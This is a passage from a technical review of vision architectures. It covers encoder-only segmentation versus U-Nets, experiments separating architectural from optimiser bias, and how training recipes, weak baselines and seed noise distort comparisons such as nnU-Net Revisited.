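The result is the Encoder-only Mask Transformer (EoMT), a ViT with a few extra queries and a small output module. PQ measures panoptic segmentation, and the AP columns are for instance segmentation, where the network outlines only countable objects.

| Removed so far | PQ | AP, small objects | AP, large objects | Images per second |
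|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.1 | 23.4 | 73.2 | 29 |
| Adapter | 56.7 | 22.7 | 72.7 | 36 |
| Pixel decoder | 56.9 | 22.1 | 73.1 | 61 |
| Multi-scale processing | 56.7 | 21.4 | 73.1 | 64 |
| Transformer decoder | 56.2 | 20.8 | 72.1 | 61 |
| Masked attention | 56.0 | 20.3 | 72.2 | 128 |

Removing all five parts lowered PQ by 1.1 points and made the system more than four times as fast. Removing multi-scale processing accounted for only 0.2 points of that drop, but the adapter was already gone by then, and all the maps were made from a single one. The 0.2 points therefore reflect the benefit of resizing one map, not of computing features at several resolutions. The first three steps together removed everything multi-scale from the queries' input and lowered PQ by 0.4 points.

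The more detailed results in the appendix show a larger effect than PQ does. Over those first three steps, AP fell by 2.0 points on small objects but only 0.1 on large ones. The third step alone lowered AP on small objects by 0.7 points and did not lower it on large objects. Multi-scale features therefore still help with small objects, as the assumption behind them predicts, even in a large and well-trained network.

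Masked attention is a clearer example of a component that eases training. A network that used it throughout reached 56.2 PQ, one that used it early in training and then phased it out reached 56.0, and one that never used it reached 53.2. The restriction therefore helped mostly during training, like the convolutional constraints that d'Ascoli and colleagues released partway through. However, part of the 3.0-point loss may have another cause, because the network without masking also had no training targets for its intermediate predictions.

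### Why the gap shrinks

Kerssies and colleagues expected the specialised parts to matter less with better pre-training and larger models. They tested this by comparing the full system with EoMT:

| Model size and pre-training | Full system, PQ | EoMT, PQ | Gap | Gap if EoMT keeps masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ImageNet-1k labels | 50.4 | 44.3 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Large, ImageNet-21k labels | 53.9 | 50.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
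| Large, EVA-02 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Large, DINOv2 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Small, DINOv2 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Base, DINOv2 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Giant, DINOv2 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

DINOv2 and EVA-02 are large-scale pre-training methods that include predicting hidden parts of an image. The gap falls from 6.1 to 1.1 points with stronger pre-training, and from 5.8 to 0.7 with a larger model. This is good evidence that a well-trained ViT can make up for most of the combined benefit of the removed parts.

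It is much weaker evidence about multi-scale features. Each gap combines the effects of all five parts, and masking is the only one that Kerssies and colleagues measure separately in every case. With ImageNet-1k labels, masking accounts for 1.6 of the 6.1 points, which leaves 4.5 for the adapter, the two decoders and multi-scale processing together. The parts were removed step by step only for the Large model with DINOv2, where the total gap was already small, so those results can't show which part mattered in the cases with large gaps.

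Differences in capacity also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Removing the parts cuts the Small system's weights by about half, from 47 million to 24 million, but the Giant system's by only 4%. Some of the Small system's 5.8-point loss may therefore come from the smaller network.

Why feature pyramids help may not matter much in practice. EoMT with a Large ViT reached 56.0 PQ at 128 images per second, while the full system with a Base ViT reached 54.4 PQ at 32 images per second. On the hardware that Kerssies and colleagues used, using computation for a larger ViT gave better results than using the same amount for specialised parts.

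### Do medical images still need a U-Net?

*Does Your ViT Still Need U-Net for Segmentation?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medical images, where most systems still use a U-Net's upward path, or decoder. Its system, EoSeg, adds queries to the last three layers of a ViT pre-trained with DINOv2. EoSeg had the best average overlap score on seven datasets of scans, tissue samples and photographs. On Synapse, a set of abdominal CT scans (18 for training and 12 for testing), its Dice score was 85.50%, compared with 80.87% for the best competitor. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that medical segmentation with modern ViTs no longer needs a U-Net-style decoder.

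The competitors make this hard to accept. The tables don't include a U-Net decoder on the same DINOv2 backbone, which is the comparison that the claim requires. They also leave out nnU-Net, a U-Net that adapts its design and training to each dataset, although the paper cites it. (Weak baselines are a wider problem in medical imaging, as a later section describes.)

The steps by which Li, Zhu and colleagues built EoSeg show how much the backbone contributes:

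| Version | Dice score on Synapse |
|---|---|
| Original ViT, no decoder | 77.74% |
| DINOv2, no decoder | 81.86% |
| With learned enlargement of the final map | 82.40% |
| With queries instead | 83.70% |
| With queries in the last three layers | 84.34% |
| With a learned combination of the three layers' predictions | 84.78% |

DINOv2 without a decoder beat the best competitor by about one point. The original ViT, evaluated the same way, scored 4.1 points lower than DINOv2 and would have lost to several of the U-Nets. These results show that a strongly pre-trained network without a decoder can beat older U-Nets with weaker pre-training, but they leave open whether a decoder would improve the stronger network.

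EoSeg also keeps part of the U-Net's idea. Inspired by skip connections, Li, Zhu and colleagues combined features from several depths, and the two steps that do this raised the score by 1.08 points. All the layers have the same resolution, so this gain comes from combining features at different stages of processing, not from different scales. The benefit may depend on the pre-trained network and the task. In a matched test on images of intestinal polyps, *DINO-MVR* (2026) got its best overlap from the last three layers of a frozen DINOv3 network, but one or two layers came close. Adding a second, higher input resolution improved both the overlap and the outlines.

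A better test of multi-scale features keeps the same backbone and changes only how the system organises the backbone's output. *SegDINO* (2026) describes such a test, in which the baseline joins features from several depths at one resolution. Rearranging those features into a pyramid raised the Dice score by 7.7 points on CT scans with small lesions, but made little difference on a dataset with large, continuous targets.

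## How can an architecture's own bias be separated from the optimiser's?

Removing part of a detector often changes both the functions it can represent and how easily SGD trains it. One way to separate these effects is to find networks without SGD. A researcher can draw a network's weights at random, keep the network only if it gets every training example right, and repeat until there are enough networks to average. Because this procedure uses no gradients, the networks' average test accuracy reflects the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Any difference between that average and SGD's test accuracy comes from the optimiser.

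A single unit with two weights shows both biases. It outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label "yes", so any weights with w₁ above zero fit. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, all directions of (w₁, w₂) are equally likely. The directions that fit span 180 degrees, and 135 of those degrees also give "yes" for the new input (1, 1), so three-quarters of the fitting units output "yes" for it. SGD starting from zero never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero in the training example, so a unit trained this way always outputs "yes" for (1, 1). If "yes" is correct, the architecture alone gives 75% accuracy on the new input and SGD adds 25 percentage points. If "no" is correct, the architecture alone gives 25% and SGD lowers that to 0%.

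### Guessing until a network fits

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave an early hint that the optimiser might matter little. A plain convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model under 13 training methods, two of which used no gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, went further with a method they call guess and check, which repeatedly draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network fits the training data.

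Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small early CNN with more than 10,000 weights. It had to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images after seeing 2 to 32 training examples. Bad solutions exist, because they could make the network classify all the training images correctly and 10,000 test images wrongly. Yet the randomly drawn networks reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the weight space than those that generalise badly.

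The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed to fit them grows exponentially with the number of examples. Random answers fit n two-class examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. With ten classes, 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ guesses.

Chiang and colleagues adjusted for the size of the weights and compared only networks with similar training losses. Training loss keeps falling after a network has classified every training image correctly, because it also measures confidence. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues say that SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction, since guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses. But finding low-loss solutions is part of what an optimiser does, so comparing at equal loss removes some of the bias the experiment was meant to measure.

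### Correcting the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, in the starting weights. They trained LeNets on eight images each of the digits 0 and 7 and tested them on all 2,008 test images of those digits. They collected 2,000 fitting networks for each method:

| Method | Random or starting weights | Average test accuracy |
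|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard, scaled to the size of each layer | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are too large for SGD. They produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the answers are right. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is how far the correct output exceeds the other. This factor is 0.27 when m is 1 and about two billionths when m is 20, so training practically stops at the first solution it reaches. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of LeNet's outputs but not which output is larger.

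Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check, all of which already fitted the training images perfectly. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. This gain can't come from a better ability to fit the data, so SGD must have moved the networks into a part of weight space that random draws seldom reach.

The architecture still contributes a good deal. Random networks that fitted the 16 images beat chance by 32.8 points, and properly initialised SGD added another 13.5.

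### Width helps SGD, and depth hurts both

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. They attribute the effect of a change to the architecture if it appears with both SGD and guess-and-check, and to the optimiser if it appears only with SGD. They tested LeNet, an FCN and a small ResNet on pairs of classes, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. Each average was taken over four training sets, with 100 networks that fit each set.

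| Change | SGD | Guess and check |
|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | Better | About the same |
| More layers | The same or worse | Worse |

For MNIST, the LeNets of different widths had between 269 and 43,746 weights. Width barely changed the chance that a random network fitted the data, or the accuracy of those that did. In the wider networks, however, SGD found solutions that left more room between the training images and the boundary between the classes. Even the narrowest network had weights that generalised well, since SGD found them with 400 training images, though not with a few dozen.

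Chiang and colleagues reported that width also improved guess and check. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the earlier study's adjustment of the loss, which didn't make losses comparable between networks of different widths. When they instead adjusted the loss by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend with width at equal loss reversed. Their conclusion relies on plain test accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

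Deeper networks fitted the training images less often by chance, and those that did fit made more mistakes on new images. SGD could sometimes compensate for this on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, so its results didn't exactly match those of guess and check. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do well with plenty of data, and guess and check can't be used to test whether random deep networks would too.

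### From 30 images to 600

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the test to ten classes and 600 training images by estimating the number of fitting networks without waiting for lucky guesses. Each weight in their CNNs was either −1 or 1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Their method, called Wang–Landau sampling, keeps a running estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

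1. Flip a few weights at random, typically three to nine.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), which favours combinations that seem rare.
3. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, so that the search tends to move elsewhere.
4. When the search has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce f toward 1 and continue.

Once the visits stay even, g is proportional to the true counts. The slowest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues then compared the most common test accuracy among fitting networks with the accuracy of gradient training, using either small batches or the full training set at each step. These are the results for their smallest network on MNIST:

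| Training images | Random fitting networks | Small batches | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

With small batches, gradient training's lead fell from 27.4 points with 30 training images to 6.7 with 600. Across three architectures and two datasets, the lead ranged from 16.7 to 27.4 points with 30 images and from 6.7 to 11.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as SGD or better.

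The trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Most of the fall in the lead came between 30 and 300 images, and from 300 to 600 the lead rose slightly in three of the six cases. The trend also depends on the measure. Random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained on the full set at each step with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in percentage points can shrink because both methods are approaching 100%.

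Width also had a different effect from the one Peleg and Hein found. Doubling the number of hidden units raised the accuracy of random networks in five of six cases, by up to 2.4 points. Pakman and colleagues suspect that such differences depend on the particular networks and datasets. Another reason for caution is that they restricted each weight to two values, whereas ordinary networks have continuous weights.

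More data can make training more likely to find good solutions, even when they occupy little of the weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measured the volumes around solutions found with different amounts of data. Some solutions that generalised well had volumes so small that training on little data was unlikely to find them. Adding examples made these volumes larger relative to those of the alternatives. The volume of good solutions therefore depends on both the architecture and the training set.

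### Why random weights favour some functions

Some functions can be produced by far more weight settings than others, so an architecture can favour them before any training. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for this preference in untrained networks, where gradient descent can't have caused it. Random weights mostly gave functions of a characteristic complexity, which was often low. The preference depends on the network's design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, link the bias toward simple functions to ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU was close to the best choice for image classification, but learned alternatives did better on some other tasks.

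Pakman and colleagues argue that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation better than the large volume of parameter space that good solutions occupy, and that the large volume is a consequence of this preference. Saying that good solutions occupy a large volume nearly restates the observation that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data generalise. A preference for simple functions, however, can be measured without knowing the correct answers for the test set.

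### Measuring bias in bits

The share of fitting solutions that generalise can also serve as a measure of how much bias a task requires. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define it as

I = −log₂ P(test error is at most ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data)

where a hypothesis is any candidate function and ε is the error we are willing to accept. Each halving of the share adds one bit.

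Suppose that in a broad class, one in 2²⁰ of the hypotheses that fit the training data generalises, and in a narrower class, one in 2⁸ does. Random sampling from the fitting hypotheses would take about a million draws to find one that generalises in the broad class and 256 in the narrower one. The task requires 20 bits in the broad class and 8 in the narrower one, so choosing the narrower class supplies 12 bits. The optimiser, or more data, has to supply the remaining 8.

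The amount depends on the task as well as the class. In the opening example with three true-or-false inputs, eight rules fitted the five observations, so identifying the right one took 3 bits. Among rules that depend on a single input, only "A" fits. Restricting the class to those rules therefore supplies all 3 bits if "A" is correct. If the correct rule is "at least two inputs are true", the restricted class doesn't contain it, so the share is zero and no finite number of bits is enough.

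### Estimating a share too small to sample

If one hypothesis in 2²⁰ has a test error as low as ε, sampling can still find examples. The share is far smaller for realistic tasks and broad hypothesis classes, and the 2023 study gave only upper bounds on the number of bits, such as 1.48 × 10¹⁶ for MNIST. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) estimate the number directly in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*. They sample hypotheses trained on the data, measure each one's test error, fit a smooth curve to the distribution of errors, and use the curve to calculate the probability of an error as low as ε.

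The curve is a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared Gaussian numbers. If each hypothesis is a weighted sum of fixed features with Gaussian weights, its squared test error is such a sum, so the curve follows from theory. Boopathy and colleagues used two reference classes. One contains smooth functions defined by a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The other contains nine-layer FCNs, each trained by gradient descent from different starting weights.

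| Task | Bits required in the kernel class | Bits required in the network class |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (recognising characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Choosing the network class supplies about 2,530 bits on MNIST but only about 930 on Omniglot, both calculated by subtraction. An ordinary network's design does not favour comparing a new Omniglot character with the examples it has just been given.

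These figures don't separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's, because gradient descent produced every network in the second class. The definition would allow the two to be separated if the networks that fit the training data came from random sampling, but random sampling is infeasible for training sets of this size.

The estimates also assume that the chi-squared shape holds at errors much lower than any the researchers observed, because a share of one in 2²⁵⁶⁸ is far too small to check by sampling. Boopathy and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more samples, but sampling doesn't reduce the term that measures how badly the assumed shape fits.

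To compare architectures, they took each model's published test error as ε and calculated the bits needed to reach it in the network class:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Street-view house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FCN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet, an early deep CNN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| DenseNet, a later and deeper CNN | Not tested | 7.2 | 507.1 |

A zero means that typical members of the reference class did at least as well as the model, not that the model has no bias. DenseNet's 7.2 bits on CIFAR-10 are hard to believe, because they imply that about one in 147 of the reference FCNs would match it. In the experiments described earlier, FCNs trained only on CIFAR-10 performed far worse than a good CNN. The ranking of the models is plausible, but the bit values probably aren't accurate.

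For a fixed task and reference class, this measure is just test error on a different scale. A lower error always means more bits, whether it comes from convolution, better augmentation or a longer training run. In 2023, Boopathy and colleagues found that some vision transformers supplied more bias for ImageNet than CNNs did, although transformers are less constrained. This fits their definition, which counts useful information rather than restrictions, but the measure can't show where that information came from.

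### Restoring an image without a training set

Another way to examine an architecture is to withhold the training set. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky did this in *Deep Image Prior* (2018). They gave a randomly initialised CNN, shaped much like a U-Net, a fixed input of random noise z, and adjusted its weights θ to reproduce a single damaged image x₀ by minimising

‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖²

"Deep Image Prior" removed noise by stopping the fitting before the network had reproduced the noisy image completely. It filled in missing regions by counting the error only at the known pixels. The network was fitted only to the damaged image, but its output looked like a clean version of that image. Any information about what images look like therefore had to come from the network's design and the fitting process.

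Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights during restoration, although people often describe the network as untrained. The network can also reproduce the noise if fitting continues long enough. Ulyanov and colleagues found that it fitted a natural photograph much faster than it fitted random noise or a photograph with shuffled pixels. Its preference for natural images is therefore in the order in which it learns, not in what it can represent.

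A simplified model shows how the architecture and the optimiser both contribute. If small changes in the weights change the output linearly, the image splits into independent patterns, and after t steps a share (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of each pattern remains to be fitted. Here η is the optimiser's step size, and λ depends on how strongly the network's weights affect that pattern. If ηλ is 0.1 for a smooth pattern and 0.001 for a noisy one, 50 steps fit 99.5% of the first and only 5% of the second. After 5,000 steps, the network has fitted more than 99% of both. Stopping early therefore helps only because λ differs between the patterns, and this difference has almost no effect on the final image if training continues long enough.

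Such preferences can also prevent learning. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, placed two classes on concentric circles in a plane within a much larger input space and filled the other dimensions with noise. A fully connected network with one hidden layer could learn the task in any plane, consistent with the rotation argument of Li, Zhang and Arora, but an 18-layer ResNet seldom generalised when the plane was chosen at random.

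Movahedi and colleagues measured the directions in which small changes to the input affect a network's output, averaged over random starting weights. Early in training, the network's response changed mainly along those directions. The ResNet generalised when they included both axes of the plane. When one axis was missing, the ResNet missed part of the signal and reduced its training error by fitting noise in other dimensions.

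### Different preferences among the same functions

Two architectures can represent exactly the same functions and still learn different ones. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018), using a fully connected network and a CNN, both without nonlinear functions. The CNN's filters are as wide as the input and wrap around at its ends. Both networks compute a weighted sum w · x and can represent any w.

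When a weighted sum can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction settles. Among all w that give every training example a lead of at least 1, the FCN approaches the direction of the one with the smallest sum of squares, however many layers it has. The two-layer CNN instead minimises

Σ |ŵₖ|, summed over the frequencies k

where ŵₖ is the amount of the k-th wave in w. A penalty on absolute values tends to set many of them to zero, so the CNN prefers solutions made of few frequencies.

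This happens because convolving two filters multiplies their Fourier coefficients. If the layers have filters u and v, the combined filter w has coefficient ŵₖ = ûₖ · v̂ₖ at frequency k, up to a scaling factor. For a given ŵₖ, the smallest possible value of |ûₖ|² + |v̂ₖ|² is 2|ŵₖ|, reached when both factors have the same magnitude. Gradient descent favours small squared weights in both networks, but in the CNN this becomes a preference for a small sum of |ŵₖ| across frequencies.

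For an input of four numbers, the patterns w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (½, ½, ½, ½) both have a sum of squares of 1, so the FCN's bias favours neither. The first contains all four frequencies with strength ½, which add up to 2, while the second contains only one frequency with strength 1. The CNN's bias therefore favours the second, broad pattern. With 1,024 inputs, the two totals would be 32 and 1.

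With L layers, the CNN's penalty becomes Σ |ŵₖ|^(2/L), which favours few frequencies even more strongly. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a solution that no small change improves to first order, so a better one may exist. The CNN's filters cover the whole input, so the result concerns weight sharing without locality.

The starting weights can change the preference too, even when the architecture and the optimiser stay the same. Let each weight of a linear predictor be wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and start every u and v at the same number α. This resembles the two-layer CNN, because any product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)². The initial prediction is zero whatever α is. Now train by very small gradient steps on one example, with input (2, 1) and target 2:

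| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Prediction for the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.40 |

Both solutions fit the example. Each step changes u and v in proportion to their current size, so training gives wᵢ = 2α² · sinh(2xᵢs), where s grows until the prediction is right. When α is large, s stays close to zero, where sinh is nearly linear, so the weights are proportional to the inputs and have the smallest sum of squares that fits the example. When α is small, s has to grow into the range where sinh is roughly exponential, so the weight with the larger input becomes far larger than the other. Only the small-α solution is nearly sparse, although the two models can represent the same functions and make the same predictions before training.

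## How do training recipes and weak baselines distort comparisons?

The starting weights alone can change what a network learns, and the networks in published comparisons between architectures usually differ in much more than their starting weights. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and measurement noise. The recipe covers the optimiser, its learning rate, the length of training, the augmentation and any regularisation penalties.

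"ResNet strikes back" left ResNet-50 unchanged and improved only its training recipe. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% with a standard 90-epoch recipe to 79.8% with 300 epochs and 80.4% with 600. Longer training was only part of the reason, because a 100-epoch recipe on smaller images already reached 78.1%. A paper that compared a new, well-trained network with the 76.1% baseline could have credited the new architecture with up to 4.3 points that ResNet-50 could also have gained from better training.

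### How much of ConvNeXt's gain came from its design?

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of the training recipe and the network design separately. They trained a ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those used for transformers, then kept that recipe fixed while they changed the network step by step into ConvNeXt, which resembles a Swin Transformer but has no attention. The amount of arithmetic stayed roughly constant, and each accuracy below except the first is an average over three runs.

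| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern recipe | 78.8% |
| More layers in the third stage | 79.4% |
| Input cut into 4 by 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Each filter covers one channel, with more channels | 80.5% |
| Wider middle section in each block | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| Filters widened from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 | 80.6% |
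| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for downsampling | 82.0% |

The recipe added 2.7 points and the design 3.2. The comparable Swin Transformer scored 81.3%, so a CNN could beat it without attention.

ConvNeXt's 3.2-point lead over its baseline doesn't isolate the value of an assumption about images. Removing activation functions added 0.7 points, although it has no obvious connection with locality or scale. Widening the filters also added 0.7, but this only recovered the accuracy lost in an earlier step that reduced the computation wide filters need. The baseline could also have been stronger. Wightman and colleagues got 79.8% from an unmodified ResNet-50 in 300 epochs, which would reduce the lead to 2.2 points, though ConvNeXt might also have improved with more tuning.

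### One recipe for everyone can still be unfair

Even when two networks are trained with the same recipe, it can suit one better than the other. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many weights. Both recipes had 300 epochs and the same batch size.

| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
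| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S when both are trained with ResNet-50's recipe, and loses when both are trained with DeiT-S's. But on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, DeiT-S won with both recipes, by only 0.2 points with ResNet-50's and by 1.3 points with its own. In *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022), ConvNeXt did so much worse than the other networks with a shared recipe, modelled on ResNet-50's, that the researchers went back to ConvNeXt's original recipe.

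Data augmentation alone can greatly narrow the measured gap between two architectures. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media*, Vargdal, Reis and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how easily fluid flows through a material from a picture of its pores. They used the same 16,000 training images and the same settings for every network. Without augmentation, the squared error of a small ViT was 6.6 times that of a small ConvNeXt. When they added all the rotations and reflections of a square, transforming the correct answers to match, the ratio fell to 1.4 and the gap in R² fell from 0.051 to 0.0004.

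Augmentation could therefore supply much of ConvNeXt's advantage, as in Waber and colleagues' work on shifted copies. The two models weren't fully matched, because a standard ConvNeXt-Small has about twice as many weights as a small ViT.

*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares its proposed network with two sets of baselines. The controlled baselines have about as many weights as the proposed network, learn from the same data and the same pre-trained teacher network, and received some tuning of their own. The others are published networks with their own pre-training, so only the controlled comparison can support a claim about the architecture.

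### nnU-Net Revisited

The most thorough case comes from medical image segmentation. Since nnU-Net, a self-configuring U-Net, was released in 2018, many papers have reported that transformers or other new designs outperform it. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) suspected that many of these gains came from extra training data, pre-training, larger networks or badly configured baselines, and ran their own tests of 19 versions of the competing methods.

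They used six datasets of three-dimensional scans:

| Dataset | Content | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| BTCV | Abdominal organs | 30 |
| ACDC | Heart | 200 |
| LiTS | Liver tumours | 131 |
| BraTS | Brain tumours | 1,251 |
| KiTS | Kidney tumours | 489 |
| AMOS | Abdominal organs | 360 |

For each dataset, they divided the scans into the same five parts for every method, trained each method five times with a different part held out each time, and averaged the Dice scores on the held-out parts. Every training run had to fit on one GPU with 40 GB of memory, and nearly all the networks were trained from scratch.

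The clearest result concerns U-Mamba, which adds Mamba layers to a U-Net. These layers read the image as a sequence, and their cost grows only in proportion to its length, unlike that of attention. The original U-Mamba paper had not tested the same network with the Mamba layers switched off. Isensee and colleagues did:

| Network | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
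| Original nnU-Net | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 83.69 | 91.89 | 80.57 | 91.26 | 85.98 | 89.04 |
| Mamba layers at the lowest resolution | 83.51 | 91.79 | 80.40 | 91.26 | 86.22 | 89.13 |
| Mamba layers throughout the encoder | 82.41 | 91.22 | 80.27 | 90.91 | 86.34 | 88.38 |

Adding Mamba layers at the lowest resolution lowered the average score over the six datasets by 0.02 points. Using them throughout the encoder (the U-Net's downsampling path) lowered it by about 0.5 points and nearly doubled the training time. Without any Mamba layers, the network still averaged 0.3 points more than the original nnU-Net. U-Mamba's reported advantage came from its residual connections (shortcuts around its layers), which the original nnU-Net lacks.

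The four transformer-based models scored below the original nnU-Net in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were on ACDC, where preprocessing also had a large effect. MedNeXt, a medical network built from ConvNeXt blocks, scored 92.65 there, compared with 91.69 for a large nnU-Net with residual connections. MedNeXt resamples every scan so that neighbouring measurements are 1 millimetre apart in all directions. When the large nnU-Net used the same spacing, its score rose to 92.64. Using that spacing also closed about half of MedNeXt's lead on BTCV and most of it on AMOS.

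Some of the researchers had created nnU-Net, and they ran most of the methods inside its framework. They point out that a CNN was also the best of the three networks they tested in Auto3DSeg, a rival framework. This is somewhat reassuring, but they mostly used default settings instead of tuning each network equally. The U-Mamba result is more reliable than the ranking of transformers because the researchers switched off only one kind of layer, which left little room for differences in configuration.

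Isensee and colleagues limit their conclusion about CNNs to networks trained from scratch on datasets of this size. They expect that transformers may do better with more data and better pre-training.

### What later tests changed

*Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by the same team, removed the transformer blocks from nine earlier medical networks. In six of them, the score fell by less than 3% or even improved, so the convolutional layers could account for most of the performance of these supposed transformers. With up to 1,000 training scans, the blocks became more useful in four of the nine networks, but only one network outperformed nnU-Net.

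They then designed transformers with very few convolutions. These are the average Dice scores over nine datasets:

| Network | Weights | Average Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 31 million | 80.73 |
| Large nnU-Net with residual connections | 102 million | 81.48 |
| MedNeXt | 62 million | 81.72 |
| Primus, medium | 147 million | 79.08 |
| PrimusV2, small | 25 million | 81.23 |
| PrimusV2, medium | 147 million | 81.43 |

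Without pre-training, PrimusV2 roughly matches the best CNNs, so the claim that transformers can't match CNNs on small medical datasets no longer holds. But PrimusV2 differs from Primus mainly in its first few layers, where it uses a small convolutional network instead of converting each block of 8 by 8 by 8 voxels directly into a vector. That change added about 2.4 points, which suggests that some locality still helps.

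Earlier transformers may have performed poorly partly for reasons unrelated to locality. When Wald and colleagues added relative position information to the attention in Primus, its average score on four datasets rose from 77.1 to 87.9. Without this information, a lower learning rate recovered some of the difference, so unstable training was partly to blame. A comparison can overstate the value of convolution when the transformer is poorly designed, or the value of a transformer when the U-Net is poorly configured.

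Other independent tests had similar results. Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *From Claims to Evidence*, trained 15 networks within the nnU-Net framework. Their own Mamba-based design matched nnU-Net on six datasets, while two ordinary transformers did much worse on the harder datasets. They used only one split of the training data, so small differences mean little. Bayer, Bhat and Maier (2026), in *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation*, got a Dice score of 0.945 from a CNN and 0.934 from the best of three transformer hybrids, but on only 21 test scans.

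Bayer and colleagues also collected published scores for one of those hybrids, UNETR, on BTCV. The scores ranged from 0.689 to 0.891 across papers with comparable settings. A new method that scored 0.80 would therefore look much better or much worse than UNETR, depending on which score its paper used as the baseline.

### Benchmark noise

Even a well-matched comparison contains noise. Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. On the smaller ImageNet-V2, the standard deviation was 0.23 points, and the best seed on one test set was not the best on the other. Reporting the best seed therefore adds a few tenths of a point that may disappear on new images.

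More seeds don't remove the uncertainty from a limited number of test images. If two networks are tested on the same n images and exactly one of them is right on a fraction q of those images, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about √(q/n). With q = 0.1, that is 1.4 percentage points for 500 images and 0.14 for 50,000.

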